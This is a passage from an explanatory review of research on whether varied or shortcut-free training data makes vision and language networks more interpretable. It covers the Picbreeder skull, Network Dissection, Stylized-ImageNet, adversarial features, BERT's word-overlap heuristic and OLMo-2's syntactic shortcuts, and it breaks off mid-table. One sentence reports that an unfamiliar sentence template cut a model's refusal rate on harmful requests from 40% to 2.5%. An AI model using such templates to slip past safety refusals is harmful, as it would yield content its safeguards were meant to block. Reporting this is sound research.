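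The results differed widely between ReLU and three other activation functions (nonlinear functions), GELU, ReGLU and SwiGLU. GELU is similar to ReLU but smooth, while ReGLU and SwiGLU apply a nonlinear function to one weighted sum and multiply the result by another. The table covers only active neurons, which account for 99.9% of the network's total weight-based importance. The last column is the product of the two before it.

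| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised (share of active) | More than half of activation from own cluster (share of specialised) | Both (share of active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 65.7% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 45.7% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 95.6% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 71.8% | 41% |

When the researchers randomised the directions of the weights, practically no neurons counted as specialised, so training produced the specialisation. The ReLU network had a lower percentage of specialised neurons than the GELU one but more in total, roughly 610 against 335, because it used about nine times as many neurons. Still, an active neuron picked at random would be much more likely to be readable in the other three networks than in the ReLU one. All four types of network trained on the same data, so data diversity cannot explain the difference.

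A specialised neuron can respond to many clusters because the coordinate that matters in one cluster also varies in the others. Suppose a ReLU neuron with a perfect specialisation score adds coordinates 7 and 32 with equal weight. It responds somewhat more in cluster 7, where coordinate 7 is near 1, but a high value of coordinate 32 activates it in any cluster. Only about 14% of its squared activation would come from cluster 7. If the neuron instead multiplies coordinate 7 by 5, adds coordinate 32 and subtracts 4, it still has a perfect score, but it barely activates outside cluster 7, which would supply over 99% of its squared activation.

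Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that, for a similar dataset and very small initial weights, each neuron's weights align with a single cluster early in training. The cluster is random for each neuron, so the network needs spare neurons to cover them all. For 25 clusters, about 196 neurons give a 99% chance of covering every one. The theorem assumes unlimited data and guarantees specialisation but not monosemanticity.

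In a second experiment with 50 clusters and overlapping directions, 22.2% of the active ReLU neurons were specialised, and 99.5% of those were active mostly in their own cluster. The right activation function for readable neurons may therefore depend on the task. These experiments show that readable neurons can arise in an ordinary network without measures designed to produce them. They do not directly test the diversity hypothesis, because the table covers only networks trained on a single dataset, with no comparison to networks trained on less data or less varied data.

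### A perfect picture from disordered parts

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest counterexample to the idea that enough data produces readable features. It studies small networks that each draw one image. The network receives a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The positions in the picture are the only inputs, so researchers can map a neuron's activation at every position and see everything it does, without having to choose which inputs to examine.

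Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user chose which of 15 images to keep, and an evolutionary algorithm produced the next generation by changing the weights of the networks behind those images and adding neurons and connections. The process had no fixed target. One line of networks eventually produced a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an ordinary layered network that performs the same calculation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same structure, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. The pictures produced by the two networks looked identical.

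The two networks' activation maps differed. The evolved network had only 24 distinct maps, and most of their organisation was easy to see, with left-right symmetry from early on and separate neurons for the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's maps were an irregular patchwork through all 12 hidden layers, and the two halves of the skull became symmetrical only at the output. The paper calls this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other.

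In the evolved network, changing one weight moved the mouth up or down and changing another made the skull wink, but changing a single weight in the trained network distorted the whole picture. The researchers printed the examples that showed both networks at their best, and published the complete set for others to check. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images, and in trained networks that used only ReLUs.

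One objection is that the trained network might have clear features in directions that don't line up with neurons. Kumar and colleagues looked for such directions with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons along which activations vary most, and still saw disorder. That search could miss a readable direction along which activations vary little. They also changed all the weights together in random directions, a check that doesn't depend on choosing directions among the neurons. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one broke up.

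### Why covering every pixel did not help

Training on every pixel determines what the network outputs at each position, but not how it computes that output. A network can draw the left eye with one group of neurons and the right eye with another, and still get every pixel correct. The loss is as low as it would be with a shared eye feature, so reducing the loss does not require merging the two groups. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as a gap between observation and intervention, since two networks can produce the same observed outputs and still behave differently when someone changes their internals.

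Tests on new inputs can't reveal the problem either, because the skull network was trained on every possible input. In modular division, by contrast, a network that memorised half of the problems failed on the other half.

Complete coverage is also different from diversity in the aspects people care about. The training data contains every pixel position but only one skull. The skull's eyes never move or change size independently of its jaw, so no example distinguishes a separate eye feature from a patchwork that happens to draw this eye. In terms of the diversity hypothesis, the data is diverse in pixel positions but not in facial parts. The result therefore refutes the claim that covering all the inputs is enough, but not the narrower claim that readable eye features need varied eyes. Researchers could test that narrower claim by training one network to draw a family of skulls whose parts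 vary independently.

The evolved network may have had something like that experience. Its ancestors drew other pictures, and people kept the networks whose changes they liked. But it also grew from a smaller network and never had to match a fixed target, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences made its neurons orderly. Kumar and colleagues expect similar disorder from other methods that pursue a single fixed objective, and do not blame gradient descent itself.

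### Getting order without new data

Later work on the same pictures suggests that changing the network's design and training can make its internals more orderly without any change to the data. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved network's sparse pattern of connections, reset the other weights and retrained it by gradient descent. With suitable settings, some of the intermediate maps became symmetrical.

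They then tried to find a good pattern of connections without copying it from evolution. Starting from a densely connected network, they repeatedly looked for pairs of neurons in the same layer with nearly identical activation maps, deleted one of each pair and retrained the rest. In one case this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining maps were clearer and mostly symmetrical. Three standard methods of removing weights left the same number but did not produce such orderly maps.

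The number of layers also mattered. The researchers changed each weight slightly and had an AI model judge whether the picture still showed the same object. The share of weights for which it did was highest at a particular number of layers, which differed from picture to picture, and fell quickly in deeper or shallower networks. This share is an imperfect measure of readability, because it also counts weights that barely affect the picture.

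Sheppard and colleagues instead added a penalty for irregular activations. A second network, an autoencoder, tries to compress each neuron's activation map and reconstruct it. The main network then minimises

task loss + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one version, the autoencoder squeezes a map of 65,536 pixels through a layer of just two neurons, so only very regular maps survive. The researchers first rescale every map to the same average and spread, which stops the network from lowering the penalty by making its activations smaller.

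On a picture of a butterfly, this produced more symmetrical maps than ordinary training did, although every network was trained on all the pixels. It did not work from every random starting point. The networks reproduced the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately, and many neurons in one network were near copies of each other. The evidence for better features is visual, and no independent raters judged them. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original skull paper.

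For modular division, they measured how many training steps a network took to solve 99% of the new problems. The table gives the median over eight runs, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

| Added penalty | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 (8) | 1,255,000 (8) |
| On neurons' activation maps | 48,000 (7) | no median (1) |
| On maps of attention weights | 8,000 (8) | 11,000 (6) |

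The penalty usually made the general solution appear sooner. Without weight decay, however, the version aimed at individual neurons prevented the general solution in seven of eight runs, so encouraging every neuron to be regular can interfere with learning the task. The step counts also do not measure whether people could describe the neurons.

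## Do varied or shortcut-free training images make vision networks easier to interpret?

Changing the training images changes what a vision network's neurons respond to, but there is little evidence that it makes more of them interpretable. Networks trained on scenes have neurons for more kinds of things than networks trained on single objects. However, people found neurons no easier to understand in networks trained on 400 million images than in networks trained on about one million. Removing a shortcut from the images changes which cues a network uses, but the main experiments on this measured accuracy rather than interpretability.

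### Counting the concepts that neurons detect

Unlike artificial datasets, photographs come with no list of the features a network should find, so Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) made one in *Network Dissection*. They combined five collections of labelled images into Broden, a dataset of 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes. Broden marks which pixels belong to each concept, except for textures and scenes.

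The researchers ran all the Broden images through a network and recorded where each channel was active. For each channel, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions, and marked the regions above it. They then compared these regions with every concept:

overlap = (pixels in both the marked regions and the concept) / (pixels in either)

A channel counts as a detector for a concept if their overlap over the whole dataset is above 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, the channel is labeled with the one that has the highest overlap. The layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has at least one detector.

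The threshold for counting a channel as a detector is low. Suppose a channel's marked regions cover 1,000 pixels, of which 200 show dogs, and dogs cover 3,000 pixels in total. The overlap divided by the combined area is 200/3,800, or 0.053, so the channel counts as a dog detector even though four fifths of its marked area shows something else. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the counts but not the ranking of networks.

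They also asked people to check the labels of channels that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones.

The number of detected concepts depends on the individual channels and not just on the information in the layer. It fell by 80% when the researchers replaced 256 channels with 256 random mixtures of them, which preserves all the information. In BERT, by contrast, random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Both the networks and the measures are very different, since Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people only the ten sentences with the strongest activations. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017),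 a longer version of the work, includes a random mixture whose most strongly activating images all seem to show heads, but it matched heads less well than a single channel did over the whole dataset.

### Scenes and objects

Bau and colleagues compared networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, with networks trained on two versions of Places, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and coasts. One version has 2.4 million images in 205 classes, and the other has 1.6 million in 365. The networks trained on Places had detectors for more concepts. The researchers think this is because a scene contains many objects, so a network that classifies scenes benefits from detecting them. For example, a stove is good evidence of a kitchen.

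The longer version of the work gives stronger evidence because it follows the same network from one dataset to the other, so differences in network design or starting weights cannot explain the changes. When the researchers took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places, the number of different object detectors fell at first and then kept rising. When they went from Places to ImageNet, the number slowly declined. In both cases, about half of the 256 channels kept detecting the same concept. Among the others, one channel switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and another from dogs to horses.

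It still doesn't isolate the effect of variety, since Places has different labels as well as different photographs, and the labels affect which objects are useful to detect. Other networks in the study show how much the task matters. One that learned to add colour to grey photographs developed almost no colour detectors. Networks trained without human labels generally had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that channels represent the concepts a task requires. Hilton and colleagues reached a similar view with CoinRun, where varied pictures did not help because the network could safely ignore the variation.

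The count may also favour Places. ImageNet has many classes of similar animals, and a channel that recognised only one breed of dog would match Broden's "dog" poorly because it would ignore most dogs. Even ten channels that each detected dogs well would add only one concept to the count. The longer version lists possible biases in the score, including biases against very specific concepts and concepts missing from Broden, such as the corner of a room, and a bias towards large networks. A network can therefore score lower because its channels are more specific, even if they are just as clear.

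The count also changed when the data stayed the same. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, reduced it significantly but barely changed accuracy (50.5%, against 50.0%). Tripling the number of channels in the last convolutional layer increased it, again with little effect on accuracy.

### Human raters and 400 million images

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked people to predict activations instead of relying on a fixed list of concepts. They picked 767 units (neurons or channels) at random from nine networks. For each unit, a person saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two other images activated it more. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would give 50%. This test comes close to the definition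 of an interpretable feature, although people never had to put the feature into words.

The researchers had two reasons to think scale might make networks easier to interpret. Networks trained on larger datasets make decisions more like people's, possibly because they rely less on spurious features. Larger networks also have more neurons, so they may need less superposition. The nine networks had 6.8 million to 89 million weights. Two designs each had two versions, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 400 million captioned images from the web.

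When people learned about the units from photographs, all nine networks scored about 80%, and most differences between them were not statistically significant. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest design in the comparison, and the newest designs did slightly worse.

This counts against the idea that adding more varied photographs automatically makes neurons easier to interpret. It is weaker evidence about narrow data, because even the smaller dataset covered 1,000 classes. In CoinRun, interpretability stopped improving at around 30,000 levels, so an experiment that started there would also have found no benefit from adding more levels. The networks trained on web images also had a different task, matching pictures with captions, which could have hidden an effect of the images.

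In both networks trained on 400 million images, later layers were clearly more interpretable than earlier ones, a difference the averages don't show. The pattern was much weaker in the same designs trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers more interpretable while making early ones less so. The diversity hypothesis could explain the improvement, since web images contain more varied objects and situations. But it does not explain why early layers would get worse, because web images presumably vary at least as much in edges and colours.

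A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. For two of the networks, the researchers made the task slightly harder by taking the test photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, and accuracy fell sharply. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, so the most extreme images probably didn't reflect a separate kind of behaviour. People had learned to recognise these images without learning much about the unit's ordinary activity.

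*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* uses a newer score that covers the whole range of a neuron's activations. A second network measures how similar pairs of images are, and a pair counts for more if both images activate the neuron strongly. When people judged which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, their judgments matched the score 79.0% of the time.

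The researchers applied the score to CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. In each of the five layers they examined, the best original neuron scored only 0.01, while the best sparse autoencoder features scored between 0.57 and 1. CLIP's varied training images had evidently not given it selective neurons, although its activations did contain directions with consistent meanings. Part of the gap may come from how the score is calculated. An ordinary neuron is likely to have a middling activation on most images, so nearly every pair of images counts toward its score, and two random images have little in common. An autoencoder feature is usually zero on most images, so most pairs don't count. The results also don't show whether narrower training images would have made CLIP's neurons less selective.

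Some classes in a dataset can also have more varied images than others. Wan and colleagues trained one network on a balanced version of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and another on a version in which some classes had few images. They compared the networks' class activation maps, which show the parts of an image a network relies on to identify a class. On the same pictures, the two networks' maps agreed closely for classes with many training images but much less for classes with few. The researchers argue that when a class has few images, those images often share similar surroundings, which the network can easily learn to use as a shortcut. The maps don't measure whether people can interpret the network's neurons.

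### Repainting ImageNet

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created a dataset that removes texture as a shortcut. They had found that when texture and shape conflict, ordinary networks usually go by texture, while people go by shape. For pictures such as a cat with elephant skin, people chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

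To make texture useless, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. This technique, called style transfer, replaces local textures but mostly preserves the outlines of objects. The new dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, has as many images as the original. The main change is that texture now varies independently of the label.

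The next table shows how often the correct class was among a network's five highest-scoring classes. It includes ResNet-50 and two versions of it that could combine information only within small image patches.

| Training → test images | ResNet-50 | 33-by-33-pixel patches | 9-by-9-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → ordinary | 92.9% | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| Ordinary → repainted | 16.4% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
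| Repainted → repainted | 79.0% | 48.9% | 10.0% |
| Repainted → ordinary | 82.6% | 53.0% | 10.9% |

A network can classify ordinary photographs surprisingly well from patches too small to contain an object's shape. Such patches are not enough for the repainted images, so ResNet-50 had to use larger structures when trained on them. After this training, its classifications matched shape rather than texture 81% of the time, up from 22%.

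On ordinary photographs, where texture is still useful, the change reduced the share of correct top answers from 76.1% to 60.2%. Geirhos and colleagues avoided this loss by training on both kinds of images and then continuing on ordinary ones, which gave 76.7%. The network trained only on repainted images was also more robust to almost every distortion they tried except blurring.

None of this shows that the network's neurons became easier to interpret. A texture neuron can be easy to describe, for example as "elephant skin". When people checked human-written descriptions of channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they approved 96% of the descriptions of texture channels and 90% of those of object channels. Replacing texture neurons with shape neurons would therefore not necessarily make a network easier to interpret.

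The two versions of ImageNet would suit a direct test of this because they have the same labels and number of images. Researchers could train the same network design on each version and ask people to predict the neurons' activations on a common set of photographs.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks rely on patterns too faint for people to notice, as well as visible ones like texture. Their evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a network give the wrong answer. They propose that many of these changes work by reversing a feature that normally predicts the label.

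Suppose the label *y* is +1 or −1. A feature *f* is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive, so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

average of [minimum over δ of *y* × *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but loses or reverses its connection with the label when someone attacks it.

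A pattern can be both invisible and reliable, as an invented example shows. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that in one class of images, half of these numbers are 0.01 higher on average and the other half 0.01 lower, in a fixed scattered pattern, and that the other class has the reverse pattern. Each number also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A shift of 0.01 is less than three steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale, so nobody would notice it.

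A network can add up all 3,072 numbers, with a plus sign where the pattern is higher and a minus sign where it is lower. The small shifts add up to 30.7, while the random variation mostly cancels out, leaving a standard deviation of 11.1 (0.2 × √3,072). The sign of the total therefore gives the correct class 99.7% of the time. But an attacker can flip the average total from 30.7 to −30.7 by changing every number by 0.02 in the wrong direction, and the picture still looks the same.

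Ordinary training does not discourage this feature, because it works on new photographs as well as old ones. It would remain reliable even with another million photographs of the same kind, unlike a memorised detail, which stops being useful when there is more data.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To show that real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues created a training set that looks mislabelled. They might take a photograph of a dog, change it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and label the result "cat". They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

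One version gave each image a random new class. The other used a fixed rule, so that all dogs might be classed as cats and all cats as ships. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10 and from a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
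| Altered, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing, because a network that learned the visible features from those images would call an ordinary dog a cat. The tested network's correct answers must therefore have come from the faint changes. In the random version, some information could have leaked through visible features, although Ilyas and colleagues cite a separate analysis by Goh that found only a small effect.

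Networks can use real regularities in photographs that no person would recognise, which may be one reason a neuron is hard to interpret. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as a network relies on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They infer this from the accuracy results and did not measure how well people understood particular neurons.

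Not every adversarial example reveals a feature of this kind. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues also allowed that adversarial examples could have other causes. So the fact that a network is easily fooled doesn't prove that its neurons respond to hidden patterns in the data.

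### A dataset without the invisible patterns

Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that mostly contains robust features. They started with a network that had already learned to resist attacks. For each training image *x*, they picked an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the network's second-to-last layer responded to it as it did to *x*. If *g* gives the activations in that layer, they searched for an image *x*ᵣ that minimised

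‖*g*(*x*ᵣ) − *g*(*x*)‖

and gave it the label of *x*. The features that the robust network used were then similar in both images. Other features came mainly from the unrelated image, so they no longer predicted the label.

A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was accurate on normal test images and fairly resistant to attacks. When the researchers used an ordinary network's activations to make the images, a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance. Both networks were trained the same way, so the difference came from the data.

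The procedure removes only the features that the robust network doesn't use. If that network had learned to recognise ducks by the water, the new images would preserve that feature too. The method also requires training a robust network first.

### Generating conflict examples automatically

The usual way to train a robust network is adversarial training. At each step, the algorithm looks for the small change to an image that increases the loss most. It then trains the network on the changed image with the original label. It therefore minimises

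average of [maximum over δ of loss(*x* + δ, *y*)]

In the example with 3,072 numbers, the attack reverses the faint pattern but leaves the visible object alone. This produces a conflict example, in which the pattern indicates one class and the object another, so a network that relies on the pattern gets a high loss. The algorithm keeps making new conflict examples as the network changes, and nobody has to collect them or know which pattern they contradict.

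In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three network designs. Each cell below gives the figure for ordinary training first, then the one for adversarial training. For common distortions, such as added noise, they used only images that both versions had classified correctly before the distortion.

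| Measure | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 56.5%, 39.8% | 69.8%, 43.6% | 76.1%, 57.9% |
| Accuracy on attacked photographs | 0.2%, 22.3% | 0.1%, 31.2% | 0.4%, 36.1% |
| Shape chosen over texture | 26.4%, 65.3% | 25.1%, 65.6% | 22.2%, 70.4% |
| Accuracy under common distortions | 35.1%, 44.9% | 58.3%, 38.8% | 56.9%, 48.8% |

Adversarial training made all three networks rely mainly on shape, even without repainted images. It also lowered their accuracy on ordinary photographs by 17 to 26 percentage points. Their resistance to attacks did not reliably extend to other changes, and two of the three became worse at handling common distortions.

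### Clearer pictures of the same neurons

Several researchers have reported that adversarial training makes a network's features look more meaningful. Zimmermann and colleagues cite Engstrom and colleagues (2019) as finding that it improves feature visualisation, the technique that produced shapeless clouds for CoinRun. Ilyas and colleagues cite Tsipras and colleagues for a related observation about gradients, which show how changing each pixel would affect the output.

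The faint pattern in the earlier example suggests why. In a network that relies on the pattern, following the gradient produces more of the pattern, which looks like static. Adversarial training makes the pattern unhelpful, so the network has to use larger differences that people can see. Ilyas and colleagues proved a limited version of this. They showed that in a simplified two-class problem, adversarial training can bring the gradient closer to the direction from one class's average to the other's.

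Zimmermann and colleagues found that people who learned about units from generated images predicted activations significantly better for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one. But real photographs were much more helpful, and with them the adversarially trained network had no meaningful advantage. Adversarial training had improved the generated images more than it had made the units themselves easier to interpret.

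Chen and colleagues used the concepts from Network Dissection to see what individual neurons detected. After adversarial training, neurons often responded to simpler patterns, such as textures and colours, instead of objects, and to fewer types of input. Yet the networks as a whole relied more on shape, and the study found that texture detectors could also be very useful for recognising shapes. A person might easily understand a neuron that detects a colour or a texture but still not know how the network combines such neurons to recognise a bird.

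They also suggest that smoother filters help networks block fine noise. Average filter roughness fell from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0. Smoothness is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation.

### Why background shortcuts survive

Adversarial training only tests features that a small change can reverse. Chen and colleagues limited each change to a total size of 3, measured as the square root of the sum of squares. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If each lies between 0 and 1, a change of size 3 spread evenly across them alters each by about 0.008, or two brightness steps.

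Replacing the water behind a duck with a forest takes a far larger change. If it alters half of the numbers by 0.3, its total size is about 82, or 27 times the limit. The attacks therefore never produce a duck in a forest, and training does not penalise a network for relying on the water. The network could even come to rely more on background shortcuts, because it has lost many of its fainter cues and small changes cannot easily disguise a large area of water.

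Singla and Feizi's network was trained on such attacks, but some of its important neurons still responded to an object's surroundings. Stylized-ImageNet has a similar limitation, because repainting a lake removes the texture of the water but may preserve the shoreline.

### When a score for single neurons misses a change

Measuring one neuron at a time can also miss changes in how neurons work together. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes. They arranged the units of certain layers on a grid and penalised differences between the weights of neighbours:

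loss = cross-entropy + α × Σ‖*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ‖²

The sum runs over neighbouring pairs, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The training images stayed the same, so this experiment is about how to measure interpretability, not the effect of data.

Their score for a single neuron is (*H*ₘₐₓ − *H*)/*H*ₘₐₓ, where *H* is the entropy of its activation, which measures how evenly the activation is spread across the classes. A neuron that responds to only one class scores 1, and one that responds equally to all classes scores 0. The average score barely changed, from 0.234 without the penalty to 0.236 with the strongest penalty.

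A causal test did find a difference. The researchers copied the activations of the 16 units most active for a class from an image of that class into the network while it processed a different image. They then compared the effect on the class's score with that of copying 16 random units. Copying the most active units had 1.68 times as much effect as copying random ones without the penalty, and 2.79 times as much with it. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 59.6%.

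The network's evidence for a class had apparently become more concentrated in a small group of units. Ranka and colleagues consider this a gain in interpretability because a researcher would have fewer units to examine, but they did not test whether people could describe those units. The difference is highly significant across 60 combinations of class and training run, but these come from only three runs at each setting. Comparing the averages for those runs gives weaker evidence, with a *p*-value of 0.082.

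The single-neuron score also counts only the image classes as concepts, a weakness that Ranka and colleagues acknowledge. A neuron that responds equally to stripes in ten of the 100 classes, and to nothing else, scores 0.5. If stripes appear in 50 classes, it scores only 0.15, although "stripes" describes it just as accurately. More varied training images could lower this score by encouraging general features that many classes share, even though, under the diversity hypothesis, these are the features people should be able to interpret.

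## Do language models show the same pattern?

Language models learn shortcuts too, even after pretraining on enormous amounts of varied text. Engineers usually adapt a pretrained model to a task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller dataset. If that dataset has too few examples where a shortcut and the intended feature give different answers, the model may rely on the shortcut even though it learned the intended feature in pretraining. The pretrained bird classifiers did the same until researchers refitted their last layers.

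### Word overlap in BERT

An early example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model that uses grammar can get this right, but so can one that answers yes whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. This word-overlap heuristic fails when the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but doesn't imply the hypothesis.

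McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how often the heuristic works in MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs. Among the pairs with complete overlap, it gave the right answer for 2,158 and the wrong answer for 261. In 133 of the 261, the premise had a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those pairs right with another shortcut, treating the extra "not" as a sign of contradiction. The other 128 conflict examples, about 5% of the pairs with complete overlap, are left to favour grammar over both shortcuts.

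After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on ordinary test pairs. The researchers also tested it on HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs they built from templates. Half of the pairs contradict the word-overlap heuristic or one of two narrower versions of it. BERT was almost always right when the heuristics were right. On pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", it scored 0%, while guessing would score 50%. Online workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and did about equally well whether the correct answer was yes or no, so their mistakes don't suggest that they used the heuristics.

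BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed. McCoy and colleagues cite Goldberg's finding that the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They doubt that fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset removed this ability. Three models without pretraining did worse on most of the conflict examples, so pretraining may have helped somewhat, but those models also differed from BERT in design.

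The researchers then added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the training data, increasing it by about 8%. BERT now did very well on HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI barely changed. To check that it hadn't just memorised the templates, they repeated the training with some templates left out. BERT did well on some of the omitted templates but scored 0% on passive sentences that implied the hypothesis. The added data still contained many passive sentences that didn't imply it, so BERT may have learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise never implies the hypothesis. These tests measured only BERT's answers, so they are evidence about generalisation, not interpretability.

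### Sentence structure as a shortcut

OLMo-2, a family of open language models, had a similar problem despite much more pretraining, on 3 trillion tokens. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of the model on 21,606 statements linking pairs such as Paris and France. Each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. For example, a statement about a country might say that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France. The wording doesn't mention geography, but its grammatical pattern appears only with countries in the training data.

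The researchers tested whether the models could still complete the facts when the wording changed. They also put facts into patterns that belonged to other kinds of fact. The table gives accuracy for the smallest and largest models, which have 1 billion and 13 billion weights.

| Wording | 1B, usual pattern | 1B, other pattern | 13B, usual pattern | 13B, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 42% | 94% | 40% |
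| Synonyms | 91% | 40% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 41% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% | 44% | 84% | 50% |

With the usual pattern, accuracy was almost as high with antonyms as with synonyms, so the models' answers depended little on what the statement meant. The larger model handled paraphrases better but lost just as much accuracy when the pattern changed. Accuracy was low with random words even in the usual pattern, so the pattern alone was not enough for high accuracy.

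The drop is hard to interpret as a mistake because the statements express only that two things are associated, so the sentence pattern is the only sign of which kind of association the question is about. If a pattern always appeared with musical genres in training, the model has little basis for completing it with a country. The results show that fine-tuning can make sentence structure a strong cue, but they don't show that the models would rely on it more than on an equally reliable cue in the meaning.

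Shaib and colleagues also tested released models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions with fixed templates. On a sentiment task with synonyms, accuracy fell from 85% to 48% for OLMo-2-7B and from 69% to 36% for OpenAI's GPT-4o when the template changed. This evidence is weaker because the researchers counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, and unfamiliar otherwise, so a model that did worse on some templates for any reason would show a gap. They also call the GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm that the model had been trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

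Sentence structure may also affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. Adding a template from data that contained no refusals cut OLMo-2-7B's refusal rate on 1,000 such requests from 40% to 2.5%. But a template from mathematics data raised it to 48%, so unfamiliar structure doesn't always reduce refusals. Shaib and colleagues recommend varying sentence structure within each subject area, so that structure depends less on subject. All of these tests measured generalisation, and none examined the models' features.

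### Removing a gender shortcut by hand

A person may be able to find a shortcut by reading the model's features, even if the training data never contradicts it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested this on a classifier that identified people's professions from short biographies. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession predicted the label equally well. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

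The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M, a small pretrained language model. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations into features, then estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's loss on the training data. For a feature *a* and an input *x*, this effect is

loss(*x* with *a* set to 0) − loss(*x*)

Running the model once for every feature would be slow, so they approximated each feature's effect with integrated gradients, the method Hilton and colleagues used on CoinRun. They kept the 67 features with effects above a threshold.

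The researchers then inspected each feature by hand, reading the passages from the Pile that activated it most and checking which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies, and set those 55 to zero. In another version, they also retrained the edited classifier on the original data.

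The next table compares this with other approaches. In concept bottleneck probing, the classifier uses only scores for how closely a text matches chosen concepts. The gender column shows how often the classifier called a man a professor or a woman a nurse, so a classifier that ignored gender would score 50%.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Match with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
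| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
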